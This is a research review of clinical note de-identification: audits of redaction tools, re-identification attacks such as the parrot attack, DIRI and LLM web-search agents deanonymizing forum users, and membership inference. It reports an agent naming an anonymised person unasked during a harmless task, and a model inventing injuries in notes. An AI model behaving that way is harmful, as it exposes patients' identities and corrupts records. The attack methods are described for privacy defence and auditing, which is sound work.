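Published scores on the 2014 notes are also hard to compare. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) collected results for large language models. Two teams reported 99% accuracy for GPT-4 without worked examples, while a third reported 41%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it can count every ordinary word left in place as correct. Counted this way, software that removes nothing is 96% accurate on a note in which 4% of the words are identifiers.

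### Results for current tools

Rule-based tools look for patterns, such as date formats, and for names on lists. Trained models learn from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. General language models need only written instructions, with or without examples. Burkin tested all three approaches, using the same scoring method, on two collections from the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data. One contained nursing notes with 889 identifiers, and the other contained 494 discharge summaries with 29,023 identifiers.

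| Tool | Approach | Nursing notes: recall / precision | Discharge summaries: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, set for high recall | language model, trained model and patterns | 99% / 54% | 95% / 96% |
| deid | rules and lists | 97% / 73% | 92% / 96% |
| Stanford/Penn | trained model | 96% / 64% | 74% / 98% |
| Philter | rules and lists | 91% / 7% | 99% / 72% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | trained model, not specifically clinical | 33% / 59% | 29% / 96% |

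No tool was best on both collections. The comparison favours DeidSharp, Burkin's own tool, because Burkin adjusted it on other notes from the same collections but ran its competitors unadjusted. The identifiers in MIMIC's summaries were also invented, because the summaries have blanks where the real ones were and Burkin filled them with made-up values. For 44% of the blanks, the context did not show what kind of identifier was missing, so Burkin inserted a name. The Stanford/Penn model found only 41% of these names but over 99% of everything else, so its low score depends on how closely the inserted names resemble real ones.

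Two audits on notes with their original identifiers give somewhat lower figures for the best tools. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine systems on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from a British hospital group. Microsoft's commercial service had the best balance of recall (95.0%) and precision (92.8%). GPT-4 reached 92.4% recall after seeing ten examples. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of the identifiers, and Stanford's TiDE found 75.9%, although the team ran TiDE without its usual list of each patient's known identifiers. If 4% or 5% of identifiers remain, the chance of a leak is above the 1% to 3% that Ford and colleagues assumed.

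Small language models can achieve high recall by deleting much of the text along with the identifiers. With five examples, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model found 99.0% of the identifiers in Kuo and colleagues' records, but its precision was 7.7%, so most of what it removed was not an identifier. Large models are more precise but slow. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took over three and a half hours to process 100 discharge summaries, while BERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, took about a minute. At those speeds, a million summaries would take about four years with Llama and eight days with BERT.

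Overall recall is also a poor measure of how well software finds patients' names, because most identifiers are not patients' names. Of the 6,901 names in the British records, 6,870 belonged to staff and only 31 to patients or relatives. Software could miss all 31 and still find 99.8% of the 17,496 identifying words. In the Texas notes, 72% of the identifiers were dates. An audit therefore needs to report recall for patients' names separately.

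### From single identifiers to whole files

A patient's whole file is much less likely to be free of leaks than a recall of 98% suggests, because misses add up. If misses are independent, the chance that a file with n identifiers has no leaks is 0.98ⁿ. For one of the ferry pilot's notes, with ten identifiers, this is 82%. If the hospital releases ten such notes, the chance falls to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%.

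Real notes vary widely in how many identifiers they contain. The table applies the same formula to the average note in four collections. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) gives the first two averages, and the other two are calculated from the totals in the Texas and Boston audits.

| Text | Identifiers | Clean at 95% recall | Clean at 98% | Clean at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford note | 7.4 | 68% | 86% | 99% |
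| 2014 i2b2 note | 20.9 | 34% | 66% | 98% |
| Texas children's cancer note | 53 | 7% | 34% | 95% |
| Boston discharge summary | 59 | 5% | 31% | 94% |
| File with 100 identifiers | 100 | 0.6% | 13% | 90% |

To keep 95% of files with 100 identifiers clean, the software would need a recall of 99.95%.

Misses are not independent. Software that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears. With the same overall recall, this leaves more files clean than the table suggests, but the remaining files each contain more leaked identifiers. Long notes may also fare worse because the software is less accurate on them. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that the F1 score of three tools, which combines recall and precision, fell by 5% to 25% as notes got longer. Auditors could avoid assuming independence by counting the files with no leaks, but Burkin, for example, did not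 report this figure.

### New hospitals and new templates

Software often does worse on notes from a hospital it was not built for. In a 2023 test by Moore and colleagues, which Burkin cites, a model trained on the i2b2 notes found 39% of the names in the Boston nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%. Developers had built deid, a dictionary tool, on those same nursing notes, which gives it an advantage there. Trained models do not always fail on notes from elsewhere. In Burkin's own tests, another model trained on i2b2 found 87% of all identifiers in a sample of the nursing notes, and the Stanford/Penn model found 96% in a different sample.

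Posada and colleagues' model, trained on Stanford notes, found 88% of identifiers at Stanford and 77% in the 2014 i2b2 notes. Recall for hospital names fell from 79% to 39%, for telephone numbers from 85% to 56%, and for record numbers from 90% to 64%. The team suspects that local abbreviations and number formats caused the drop but did not examine the missed identifiers. Part of the drop comes from strict scoring, as the model still covered 95% of the identifying characters in the i2b2 notes.

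Some models transfer better. Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on Boston discharge summaries, and it reached 98% recall on Canadian referral letters, almost as high as on other Boston summaries. However, they had filled both collections with invented identifiers from the same software, so both contained the same kinds of names and numbers. Transfer between hospitals would probably be harder with real identifiers.

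Even within one country, hospitals record identifiers very differently. Casey, Dunbar and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned*, marked identifiers in 2,000 discharge summaries at each of three Scottish sites. They counted 6,171 names at one site and estimated 31,050 at another. For addresses, telephone numbers and similar details, the figures were 294 and about 42,000. The first site's system automatically removes page headers and footers, which takes out many identifiers before any de-identification software runs.

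Performance can also decline at a hospital that has not changed its software. Casey and colleagues checked a commercial tool already in use and found an F1 score of 80% for dates and patient numbers, against a target above 95%. The hospital's templates and processing had changed since the vendor trained the tool. Audit results therefore apply to one tool on one hospital's notes at one time, and a custodian who relies on an old audit may not notice that the tool has started to miss identifiers.

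### Identifiers that people miss too

Recall depends on the gold standard being complete. In the British audit, Kuo and colleagues compared two clinicians' marks and found that every disagreement was over an identifier that one of them had overlooked. The first clinician marked 98.6% of the words that the second had marked, and the second marked 96.7% of the first's. If they overlooked words independently, about 0.05% of identifying words would be missed by both (1.4% × 3.3%).

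However, people who follow the same instructions can miss the same identifiers. In the Texas audit, Palacios and colleagues noticed that language models had removed 414 items that looked like identifiers but were not in the gold standard. The scoring had counted these removals as mistakes. An expert checked 49 of them and confirmed that all 49 were real identifiers, including "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, building names and operating room codes.

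The team then re-marked the ten notes in which the models and the gold standard disagreed most. Marking the newly confirmed terms wherever they occurred added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On these ten notes, the measured recall of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with general instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, because the model had missed almost all of the added identifiers. When the team's instructions named the local types of identifier, recall rose to 98.0%.

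The 12.5-point drop in recall overstates the usual error, because the team chose the ten notes with the most disagreement. Most of the added items also pose little danger by themselves, since 209 were place terms and anyone who receives notes from Texas Children's Hospital probably knows where they came from. The rest were nine names and nine other identifiers. The names matter more for patients' safety than the overall drop in recall.

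### Differences between patient groups

Protection can also be weaker for some patients than average recall suggests. Zambare and colleagues trained several models on Boston notes filled with typical American identifiers, then tested them after replacing these with identifiers typical of other languages. BERT's recall fell from 99% to 83% for French identifiers, 80% for Mandarin and Hindi, 77% for Spanish and 75% for Bengali. If misses are independent, a model with 99% recall finds all the identifiers in a ten-identifier note 90% of the time, but a model with 75% recall does so only 6% of the time.

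The gap is probably smaller for real patients, because the team changed addresses and telephone numbers as well as names, whereas a patient with a Bengali name in Boston has a Boston address. Still, the surname is often the most revealing item in the note. The large Llama model had a recall of at least 95% for all five languages, but it also removed more ordinary text.

More varied training data largely solved the problem for small models. After the team trained them on identifiers from several languages and English-speaking countries, recall stayed above 95%, even for a group the team had left out of the training. Differences between men's and women's names were generally below five percentage points.

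### Medical content removed by mistake

Precision alone does not show how much medical content the software removes, because precision also depends on how many identifiers the notes contain. In Burkin's nursing notes, which average fewer than one identifier each, DeidSharp had a precision of 54% but removed only 0.6% of the non-identifier text. Philter, with a precision of 7%, removed 7.8% of it.

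The importance of the lost words also varies. Aghakasiri and colleagues took 500 wrongly removed items from each of three tools and had a computer scientist and a physician judge whether each removal changed the medical content. On Boston discharge summaries, between 252 and 444 of the 500 did. On Canadian referral letters, the range was 14 to 89. Physicians then rated at least two thirds of these changes as serious for every tool.

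On the referral letters, the Llama model had the highest share of harmful removals, 89 in a sample of 500 wrong removals. The share for Deidentify, a rule-and-model hybrid, was 22 in 500. But Llama made only 2,404 wrong removals in total, while Deidentify made 18,485. Scaled up, that is about 430 harmful removals for Llama and 810 for Deidentify, so Llama probably did less damage overall.

Language models can also add text. One small model in Kuo and colleagues' audit invented injuries and follow-up appointments. A researcher who received such a note could not tell the invented details from the patient's history.

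### Details that audits do not count

The lists of identifiers used in these audits usually leave out most quasi-identifiers. According to Casey and colleagues, the team that marked the 2014 i2b2 notes considered including indirect risks but decided they were too hard to mark. The Scottish sites did include occupations, so "ferry pilot" would have counted there, but their annotators agreed less about occupations than about most names. For example, they disagreed over whether "police" is an identifying detail in a sentence about officers finding a patient.

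Baroud and colleagues tested how consistently people and software can find their nine categories of indirect identifier, which appear in the first section. Their two annotators agreed well overall, with an F1 score of 0.87, but only because most of the passages were simple expressions of time. Agreement was 0.59 for the circumstances of an accident or incident, and 0.41 for leftover or indirectly described direct identifiers, such as "lives in a halfway house" in place of an address.

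The software showed the same pattern. A BERT model that the team trained on most of the summaries found 93% of the indirect identifiers in the remaining 25. It found 97% of the time expressions but only 23% of the accidents and incidents. It found 71% of the passages on jobs, insurance and criminal history, though the test included only 14 of these. The passages most likely to help a newspaper reader identify a patient were therefore among those the model missed most often. General language models that the team prompted without training found less than half of the passages. *DP-IPI* (2026), which proposes differentially private rewriting to hide such details, says they are hard to detect because they are rare and their wording varies.

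In Edinburgh, Casey and colleagues looked for indirect identifiers without fixing the categories beforehand. They used software to group similar sentences from about 89,000 discharge summaries, covering one year at three hospitals. They then reviewed the label of each group and read the reports behind those that suggested a privacy risk. The risks fell into six categories: unusual diseases or medical events, social circumstances, places and organisations, mental health, police involvement, and crime. When one kind appeared in a patient's report, others often appeared in later reports on the same patient. A patient who attends hospital often therefore accumulates identifying details, even if no single summary contains many. The method cannot show how common these details are, because the team read only the groups whose labels looked risky.

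Language models could speed up such searches. In *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records*, Falis, Gruber and colleagues (2025) found that a model could pick out rare identifying details in patient records, but many of the passages it flagged were false positives or would not have identified anyone. Whether a detail identifies someone can depend on facts outside the note. For example, a note may show that a patient is a ferry pilot, but not whether his island has another one.

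Audits therefore count leaked identifiers, not patients whom someone could name. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* describes an early system, Scrub, that located 98% to 100% of explicit identifiers, yet removing them did not ensure anonymity. A leak also doesn't prove that someone could name the patient, since the leaked item may be a ward or a date. Researchers have to attempt re-identification to find out how often the remaining details lead to a name. Audits also provide no evidence about membership, because removing the identifiers from the pilot's letters leaves the letters in the HIV clinic's corpus.

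## Re-identification experiments: naming the patient behind a note

In a re-identification experiment, researchers remove the identifiers from notes whose patients they know, then count how often an attacker, either a person or a program, matches a note to the right patient. Some experiments only test whether the attacker can spot an identifier that the software missed or fill in a redacted word. Some attackers start with only the notes, while others also have a complete list of the hospital's patients. The results depend on this starting knowledge at least as much as on the method of attack.

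### Picking out real names among invented ones

Hospitals use surrogates to disguise the identifiers that software misses, a method Carrell and colleagues call "hiding in plain sight". In their 2013 pilot test, readers found only about 10% of the real identifiers left in the notes, and Scaiano and colleagues use the same figure in their risk formula.

In 2020 Carrell and colleagues ran a larger and more aggressive test. They started with 2,000 documents from each of two healthcare organisations and produced 100 notes per organisation in which software had replaced the identifiers it found with surrogates. Four readers, two from inside the originating organisation and two from outside, then searched for the real identifiers that remained.

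| Type of identifier | Share of real ones that readers found | Share of readers' guesses that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' names | 23% | 57% |
| Doctors' names | 25% | 37% |
| Organisations | 45% | 55% |
| Dates | 32% | 26% |
| Ages | 9% | 37% |
| All types | 27% | 37% |

The overall figure of 27% is more than double what earlier tests found. Insiders did better than outsiders (32% against 22%), perhaps because they recognised local names. Readers missed more than three quarters of the patients' names, but most of the names they did pick out were correct.

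An attacker can train a program to help find the real identifiers left in shared notes. In 2019 Carrell and colleagues described a "parrot attack" in which they imagined that a health system in Washington State had shared 800 outpatient notes after replacing the identifiers its software detected with invented surrogates. The attacker marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, whether real or invented, and trained a program on those marks. Most of the marked items were surrogates, so the program learned to find the same kinds of identifier as the health system's software. The attacker then ran it on the other half and reviewed the output by hand. An identifier that the attacker's program missed was probably one that the health system's software had also missed, and therefore real. The attacker correctly picked out 211 of 310 leaked identifiers (68%) but also wrongly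 picked 191 surrogates, so about 52% of the guesses were right.

These rates are well above the near-zero chance of recognition that Ford and colleagues assume. If software misses 3% of identifiers and a note has ten, an approved researcher's chance of picking out at least one real identifier is about 3% at the 2013 rate, 8% at the 2020 rate and 19% at the parrot attack's rate. Picking out an identifier is not the same as naming the patient, and an attacker whose guesses are wrong half the time has to check each one against another source. The parrot attack also takes hundreds of notes and much marking by hand, so a merely curious reader is unlikely to try it.

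Many notes do not have this protection. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* reports that most de-identification software cannot produce realistic replacements. CliniDeID, one of the exceptions, chooses a random substitute for each identifier and uses it throughout the record. This keeps the notes readable but makes an identifier that the software missed easier to spot. If the patient is called "Thomas Benjamin" nine times and "John Smith" once, a reader can guess that "John Smith" is the real name.

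### Matching notes to a list of patients

Carrell's attackers looked for identifiers but did not try to find the patients. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tried to match whole notes to people, using the records of about 21,000 heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York.

Their attack begins with a note that de-identification software has already masked with asterisks. One neural network reads the masked note and turns it into a long list of numbers, called a vector. A second network does the same with a patient's profile, a row from the hospital's database with up to 14 fields, such as sex, date of birth, address, record number and the date of the note. To compare a note x with a profile y, the system multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a score s(x, y). It learns from notes that the team has already matched to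 patients, adjusting both networks until true pairs score high and false pairs score low. Given a new note, it scores every profile on the list and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(s(x, y)) / Σ exp(s(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over all patients y′ on the list. The system then names the patient with the highest probability. Each network runs only once per note or profile, rather than once for every possible pair, so a single graphics card can do the matching in seconds.

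With almost no masking, the system identified the right patient about 90% of the time. A ClinicalBERT model protected the notes best of the three de-identification tools the team tried. Using it to mask 5% of the text cut the attack's accuracy to about 40%, and masking everything it flagged, over 20% of the text, cut accuracy to 9%. That is still far above chance, since a random guess from the list of several thousand patients would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

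However, the 9% applies to notes that the team chose because they were easy to match. When it used the first note on file for each patient, accuracy was 5%. The team then chose notes that repeated as many of the profile fields as possible, and accuracy rose to 16%. It also let the model read the first 512 word fragments of each note instead of 128, and chose notes by what those fragments contained, which raised accuracy on the training notes to 90%. The examples in the paper are hospital reports that open with a printed block of names, addresses and record numbers, so software has more to remove than in an ordinary progress note and more chances to miss something. The team traced about half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes to quasi-identifiers. Some of the others may have relied on direct identifiers that ClinicalBERT missed.

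DIRI is also a closed-world test, because the right patient is always on the list. The probabilities add up to 1 across the list, so the system has no way to indicate that the patient is not on it. A short list makes the task much easier. In one case the system identified a patient from age, sex and city of origin alone because nobody else in the database shared all three, though many people in the general population would. The system can also be wrong when its confidence is high. The paper gives three examples of lightly masked notes that were matched to the wrong patient with a probability of 95% to 99%, although the notes still contained record numbers.

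The attacker in this experiment has the hospital's own table of addresses and record numbers, plus tens of thousands of other notes that have been masked by the same tool and matched to patients. Few people outside the hospital could get all that, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is therefore a poor guide to what a stranger could do, but the method works well as an audit. Before sharing its notes, a hospital can run the attack on them to see which ones it can still match to patients. It can then mask more text and repeat the test until the match rate falls below a limit, such as 1%. In this experiment, even masking a fifth of the text did not bring the rate below 1%.

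### Inferring what the software removed

Better masking may not help if the medical content itself points to the patient. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, make this argument with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. A patient's identity, I, has arrows to three kinds of fact: sensitive details S, such as birth date and postal code, medical facts M, such as diagnoses, and other facts N, such as hobbies. All three have arrows to the note, X, because the doctor writes the note from them. De-identification cuts the arrow from S to the note. It leaves two indirect routes between the note and the details that the software removed:

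X ← M ← I → S

X ← N ← I → S

In their example, a note describes a pregnant patient who loves dressage. Even with the birth date and postal code removed, a reader can infer that the patient is an adult woman who probably lives in a wealthy area. A reader could also infer from the ferry pilot's note that he lives near the sea, even after the hospital has removed the island's name.

The argument is sound, because as long as illness and occupation vary from place to place, a useful note will carry some information about where the patient lives. But the graph doesn't measure how strong these relationships are, so it cannot show whether the information is enough to identify anyone. For example, knowing that a patient is pregnant and likes dressage rules out most of a city's residents but may still leave thousands of women.

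Jiang and colleagues measured the strength of the two routes using 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. They redacted the notes with Philter and trained BERT to predict which borough each patient lived in.

| What the model read | AUC for the patient's borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 0.500 |
| Diagnosis only | 0.586 |
| Redacted note | 0.784 |
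| Full note | 0.828 |

The diagnosis alone gave a weak signal, but redaction lowered the AUC by only 0.044. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. Predicting the borough is a weak test of this claim. A full note that contains the patient's name identifies the patient outright, yet the model that read full notes still often failed to tell the boroughs apart, perhaps because many notes mention no address. The small drop in AUC shows that redaction hid little about boroughs, but it does not measure how much removing names and record numbers protects patients. The model that read redacted notes may also have used identifiers that Philter missed. A leftover abbreviation for a clinic in Brooklyn, for example, would have raised its score.

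Jiang and colleagues then tried to get from the redacted notes to individual patients. They trained models to predict six attributes:

- the patient's sex
- the borough, with "other" as a sixth option
- the year of the note, from 2012 to 2021
- the month of the note
- whether the patient's area had an income above or below the median
- whether the insurance was public or private

The models beat random guessing on all six, even with only 1,000 training examples, and predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. The attacker looks up everyone in a patient database who fits the predictions and picks one of them at random. The attacker can also hedge, for example by accepting the three likeliest boroughs instead of one. The patient is then more likely to be in the matching group, but the group is larger. The chance of success is

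P(patient is in the group) × 1/(number of people in the group).

The team tried every combination of settings, and the best one reached 0.34%. An attacker who ignored the notes and always guessed the most common values could reach at most 0.0091%, about 37 times less.

The 0.34% is a calculated probability, not a count of re-identified patients. Jiang and colleagues got the first factor by multiplying the success rates for the six attributes, which assumes that errors in one are unrelated to errors in another. A real attacker would also not know in advance which settings work best.

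The choice of attributes limits who could carry out the attack. Jiang and colleagues use the note's year and month as a stand-in for the patient's date of birth, but these help only if the attacker's database records when each person went to hospital, and a voter list does not. An attacker with a public list of names and addresses could use at most sex, borough and area income, which divide people into 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 groups. In a city of eight million, the average group would have over 300,000 members.

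### Does 0.34% mean 800,000 Americans?

Jiang and colleagues apply their rate to the 278 million Americans who live in urban areas and warn that accepting it would expose over 800,000 people. The multiplication gives about 945,000. The larger problem is that the rate depends on how many candidates the attacker has to choose from.

Suppose the patient is in the predicted group 20% of the time and the group has 59 members. An attacker who picks a member at random has a 20%/59, or 0.34%, chance of naming the right patient. In a population ten times as large with the same mix of people, the same predictions would fit 590 people, and the chance would fall to 0.034%. The attacker would have ten times as many patients to try but would succeed a tenth as often, so the expected number of correct identifications would stay the same.

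In the experiment that number was about 58, or 0.34% of the roughly 17,000 patients whose notes the team attacked. The candidate database was probably of similar size, because a random guess among 11,000 people would be right 0.0091% of the time, which matches the baseline. If an attacker used the same six attributes on a single list of all urban Americans, the expected number of correct identifications would still be about 58. The paper's smaller extrapolation, to about 170 patients in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV, has the same flaw.

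A total near a million would be possible only if the attacker had a separate list for every 17,000 patients, about 16,000 lists, and knew which list each note belonged to. Hospitals do keep such lists, so someone who stole one hospital's register of visits and its redacted notes could achieve something like the experiment's 0.34%. A national attacker might also predict more attributes, such as the state, to divide the population into smaller groups, but the experiment does not show how much that would help.

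For some patients, though, 0.34% understates the risk. The attack reduces each note to six coarse labels and ignores the rest, including "ferry pilot" and the rare tumour. Jiang and colleagues call their estimate conservative because a real attacker would use sources such as social media to narrow the group instead of picking at random. One search might be enough to identify the ferry pilot, although there may be nothing more to find for a patient with a common illness and no unusual details. Because 0.34% is an average over 17,000 patients, it does not show how many of them have notes as revealing as his.

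### Language models and online accounts

Both hospital teams used models with little more than 100 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The latest language models can pick out the distinctive details in a text, search the web for them and compare the candidates. So far, researchers have mostly tested this on non-clinical text.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summaries to agents with web search. The agents named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

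To test the attack on a larger scale, the team also matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts on a fixed list. A language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, and a similarity search found the 100 closest candidates. Further models chose among these and gave each choice a confidence rating, so the attacker could discard doubtful answers. With 1,000 candidates, this method found 68% of people at 90% precision. With 89,000, it still found 55%. An older method devised for film ratings found 0.1%.

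The success rate did not fall in proportion to the size of the list, whereas it would in Jiang and colleagues' attack. A proportional fall would have taken it from 68% to below 1%. The rate held up better because forum users reveal much more specific details than sex and borough. Few people share the same former employer, university and technical interests, however long the list. A large population would also do little to protect a patient whose note had as much distinctive detail, if the same details appeared somewhere public.

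These users were easier targets than most because they had openly linked their accounts and described the same career in both places. The attack did much worse when a person's two sets of posts had less in common. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match the posts of people who discussed films in several Reddit communities, linking their posts in one community to their posts in others using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, the attack found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

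The team also tested its agents on people who had not identified themselves. Anthropic, an AI company, had published redacted interviews with scientists about their work. The agents named 11 scientists from 33 of these interviews, and the team judged nine of the names correct after checking by hand. Scientists are unusually easy to trace because their projects appear in published papers under their names.

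### Court cases, celebrities and what the model already knows

Court records resemble clinical notes more closely, because an official writes them about someone else. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had masked the identifying details. Their program searches background documents for passages that might fit a blank, and a language model uses those passages to fill it in. The program keeps each answer in place as it moves to the next blank. It repeats the process with the blanks in several different orders and combines the results. Charpentier and Lison trained the search component on Wikipedia biographies, where it could learn to find relevant passages without relying on names.

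The results depended mostly on the background documents. With court summaries, legal reports and machine-written articles about the cases, the best version restored 15% of the masked details exactly, and about 7% of the direct identifiers. When the collection also contained the original judgments, it restored 57% of all details and over 81% of the direct identifiers. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised the overall score from 49% to 57% when the judgments were included, but only from 14.5% to 15.3% when they were not. Charpentier and Lison used a small model, so a larger one might have done better in both conditions.

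In *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, Ochs and Habernal (2026) argue that many experiments exaggerate the danger because the model already has access to the answers. They point out that the judgments and Wikipedia biographies in Charpentier and Lison's earlier work were probably in the model's training data. In *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation*, Patsakis and Lykousas had GPT-3 guess celebrities from descriptions without identifiers. It identified 59% of them, and 50% when surrogates replaced the identifiers. But these celebrities, unlike the ferry pilot, appeared in GPT-3's training data. In a test on Swiss court rulings, GPT-4 named five of seven people, but the researchers had given it news articles that contained the names.

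For their own test, Ochs and Habernal chose text that an open model from OpenAI was unlikely to have seen in training. They used 28 Czech court announcements, which courts post online for at most 30 days, and transcripts of 41 little-watched travel videos uploaded after the model's release. The model had three guesses at each masked item, and only exact matches counted. It restored 19% of the items in the video transcripts and 5.5% in the court announcements. For people's names, the figures were 15.5% and 0.8%.

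The court announcements are probably the better guide to clinical notes, because they are official documents about private individuals. However, Ochs and Habernal had machine-translated them, which may have made exact matches harder. Individual documents also differed widely from the averages. The model restored 36% of the items in the worst-affected court announcement and over half in the worst-affected video transcript, but none in about a third of all the documents.

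Ochs and Habernal conclude that researchers need truly private text to establish how well redaction works, and that public researchers can rarely get it. Their university's ethics board refused to let them use leaked documents. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to DIRI or to Jiang and colleagues' study, because both teams attacked private hospital records with models that had learned only from general text before the teams trained them. But neither team gave a current language model both real clinical notes and web access.

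### Patients who have written nothing online

All the successful attacks on online accounts compared two texts about the same person. The ferry pilot's note contains drug doses, blood results and a description of the tumour. If he has no social media accounts, an agent would find none of these under his name on the web. The note also lacks the opinions and turns of phrase that help to match forum users, because a doctor wrote it.

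Other people may have written about him. The ferry company may list its pilots, the island's newspaper may have reported his return to work, and relatives may have appealed for money for his treatment. From the company's page, an agent might narrow the note down to four pilots of about the right age. If the newspaper mentioned that one of them had been away for an operation, the agent could be nearly certain that he was the patient. Avoiding the internet therefore protects a patient only partly, and less if the illness or accident was newsworthy.

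An attacker who tried every note would also name many people wrongly. Suppose enough public information exists to identify one patient in ten, and an agent performs as it did on the 338 forum users. In 1,000 notes, it would name 67 of the 100 identifiable patients correctly and seven wrongly. Lermen and colleagues expect a careful attacker to guess wrongly no more often on ordinary profiles than on the ones they tested. If the agent also gave wrong names for 7% of the other 900 patients, it would make 63 more mistakes, and fewer than half of the names it gave would be right.

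The low cost does carry over to clinical notes. Lermen and colleagues say their agents used the same clues a skilled investigator would, but at a much lower cost. At one to four dollars per person, an attempt on each of the 145,915 patients in MIMIC's discharge summaries would cost roughly $150,000 to $600,000. A human investigator who needed several hours per patient would take centuries. Risk estimates that assume attackers will give up because the work is tedious may therefore be out of date.

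An agent may also name someone when nobody has asked it to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes tests in which agents received anonymised material and other sources of information. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases while working on an apparently harmless task, and GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when instructed to identify the person. A researcher who asks an agent to look up cases similar to an unusual patient's could likewise receive the patient's name. A secure data environment that blocks web access would prevent this, but a signed promise not to identify anyone would not, because the researcher never intended to. Rewriting the notes might help, although *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations of such defences considered only language models without web search.

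None of these experiments measured how often readers recognise a patient they know. Language models add little to that risk.

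## Membership inference experiments on datasets and trained models

In a membership inference experiment, researchers know whose records went into a dataset or a model, and they count how often an attack can correctly determine this. The first well-known experiment used DNA, and the attack needed only a table of averages.

### Detecting one person in pooled DNA

Genetic studies of disease used to publish tables showing how common each genetic variant was among, for example, 1,000 people with diabetes. The tables contained no individual's DNA, so researchers considered them safe. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that anyone with a person's DNA profile could use such a table to test whether that person was in the group.

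At each position in the genome, a person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, which gives a personal frequency y of 0, 0.5 or 1. The test compares y with the variant's frequency m in the pool and its frequency p in a reference population of similar ancestry:

D = |y − p| − |y − m|.

D is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. The test averages D over many thousands of positions and checks whether the average is clearly above zero.

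A single position in the genome provides almost no evidence of whether someone's DNA is in a pool. Suppose 30% of the gene copies in the population carry a variant. Adding someone with two copies of the variant to a pool of 1,000 people raises the variant's frequency in the pool by about 0.0007, while chance alone typically moves it by 0.010. But over 10,000 independent positions with shifts of this size, the person's shifts add up to 7, while the chance movements mostly cancel out and total about 1. Homer and colleagues could detect people who had contributed less than 1% of the DNA in a mixture.

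The US National Institutes of Health responded in 2008 by taking such tables off its public websites and requiring researchers to apply for access. In 2018 it reopened most of them but let institutions keep the restrictions on studies they considered sensitive.

The same reasoning applies to text. Suppose an HIV clinic publishes only a table of how often each word occurs in its letters. Someone who has one of the ferry pilot's letters could check whether its unusual words are more common in the clinic's table than in other hospitals' letters. If the clinic releases the de-identified letters themselves, that person could simply search them for the letter's wording. Either way, learning that the pilot's letters are in the collection reveals his diagnosis.

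Researchers have hardly tested membership inference attacks on collections of notes. Nearly all the evidence on clinical text comes from attacks on trained models, in which the attacker never sees the collection and infers membership from the model's behaviour.

### How attacks on models work

A language model assigns a probability to each word in a text. Its loss on the text is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a low loss means the model predicted the text well. Training usually lowers the loss more on the training texts than on other texts. The simplest attack therefore classifies a note as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold.

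One membership inference attack exploits overfitting, where a model performs better on its training data than on new data. Suppose a model that assigns diagnoses is right for 95% of its training patients and 80% of new patients. An attacker who knows the true diagnoses can guess that every patient the model diagnoses correctly was in the training data. The true positive rate is then 95% and the false positive rate 80%. The attacker's advantage is the difference between them, 0.15, which equals the gap in accuracy.

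Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved a general version of this result. Let L be the loss on a record and B the largest loss possible. If the attacker calls a record a member with probability 1 − L/B, the advantage is

E[1 − L/B | member] − E[1 − L/B | non-member] = (E[L | non-member] − E[L | member])/B,

or the gap in average loss divided by B. Other attacks can do better than this one, so a small gap doesn't prove that a model is safe.

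A loss threshold is also unreliable because loss depends on how predictable a note is, as well as on whether the model trained on it. Any clinical model predicts "the patient tolerated the procedure well" easily, whether or not it trained on the note in question. An account of a rare tumour may have a high loss even in a model that did train on it. Attackers can correct for this by comparing the target model with a reference model that did not train on the notes. If the tumour note has a loss of 2.0 in the target model and 3.5 in the reference model, the target model probably trained on it. If a routine note has a loss of 1.0 in both, its low loss is not evidence that the target model trained on it.

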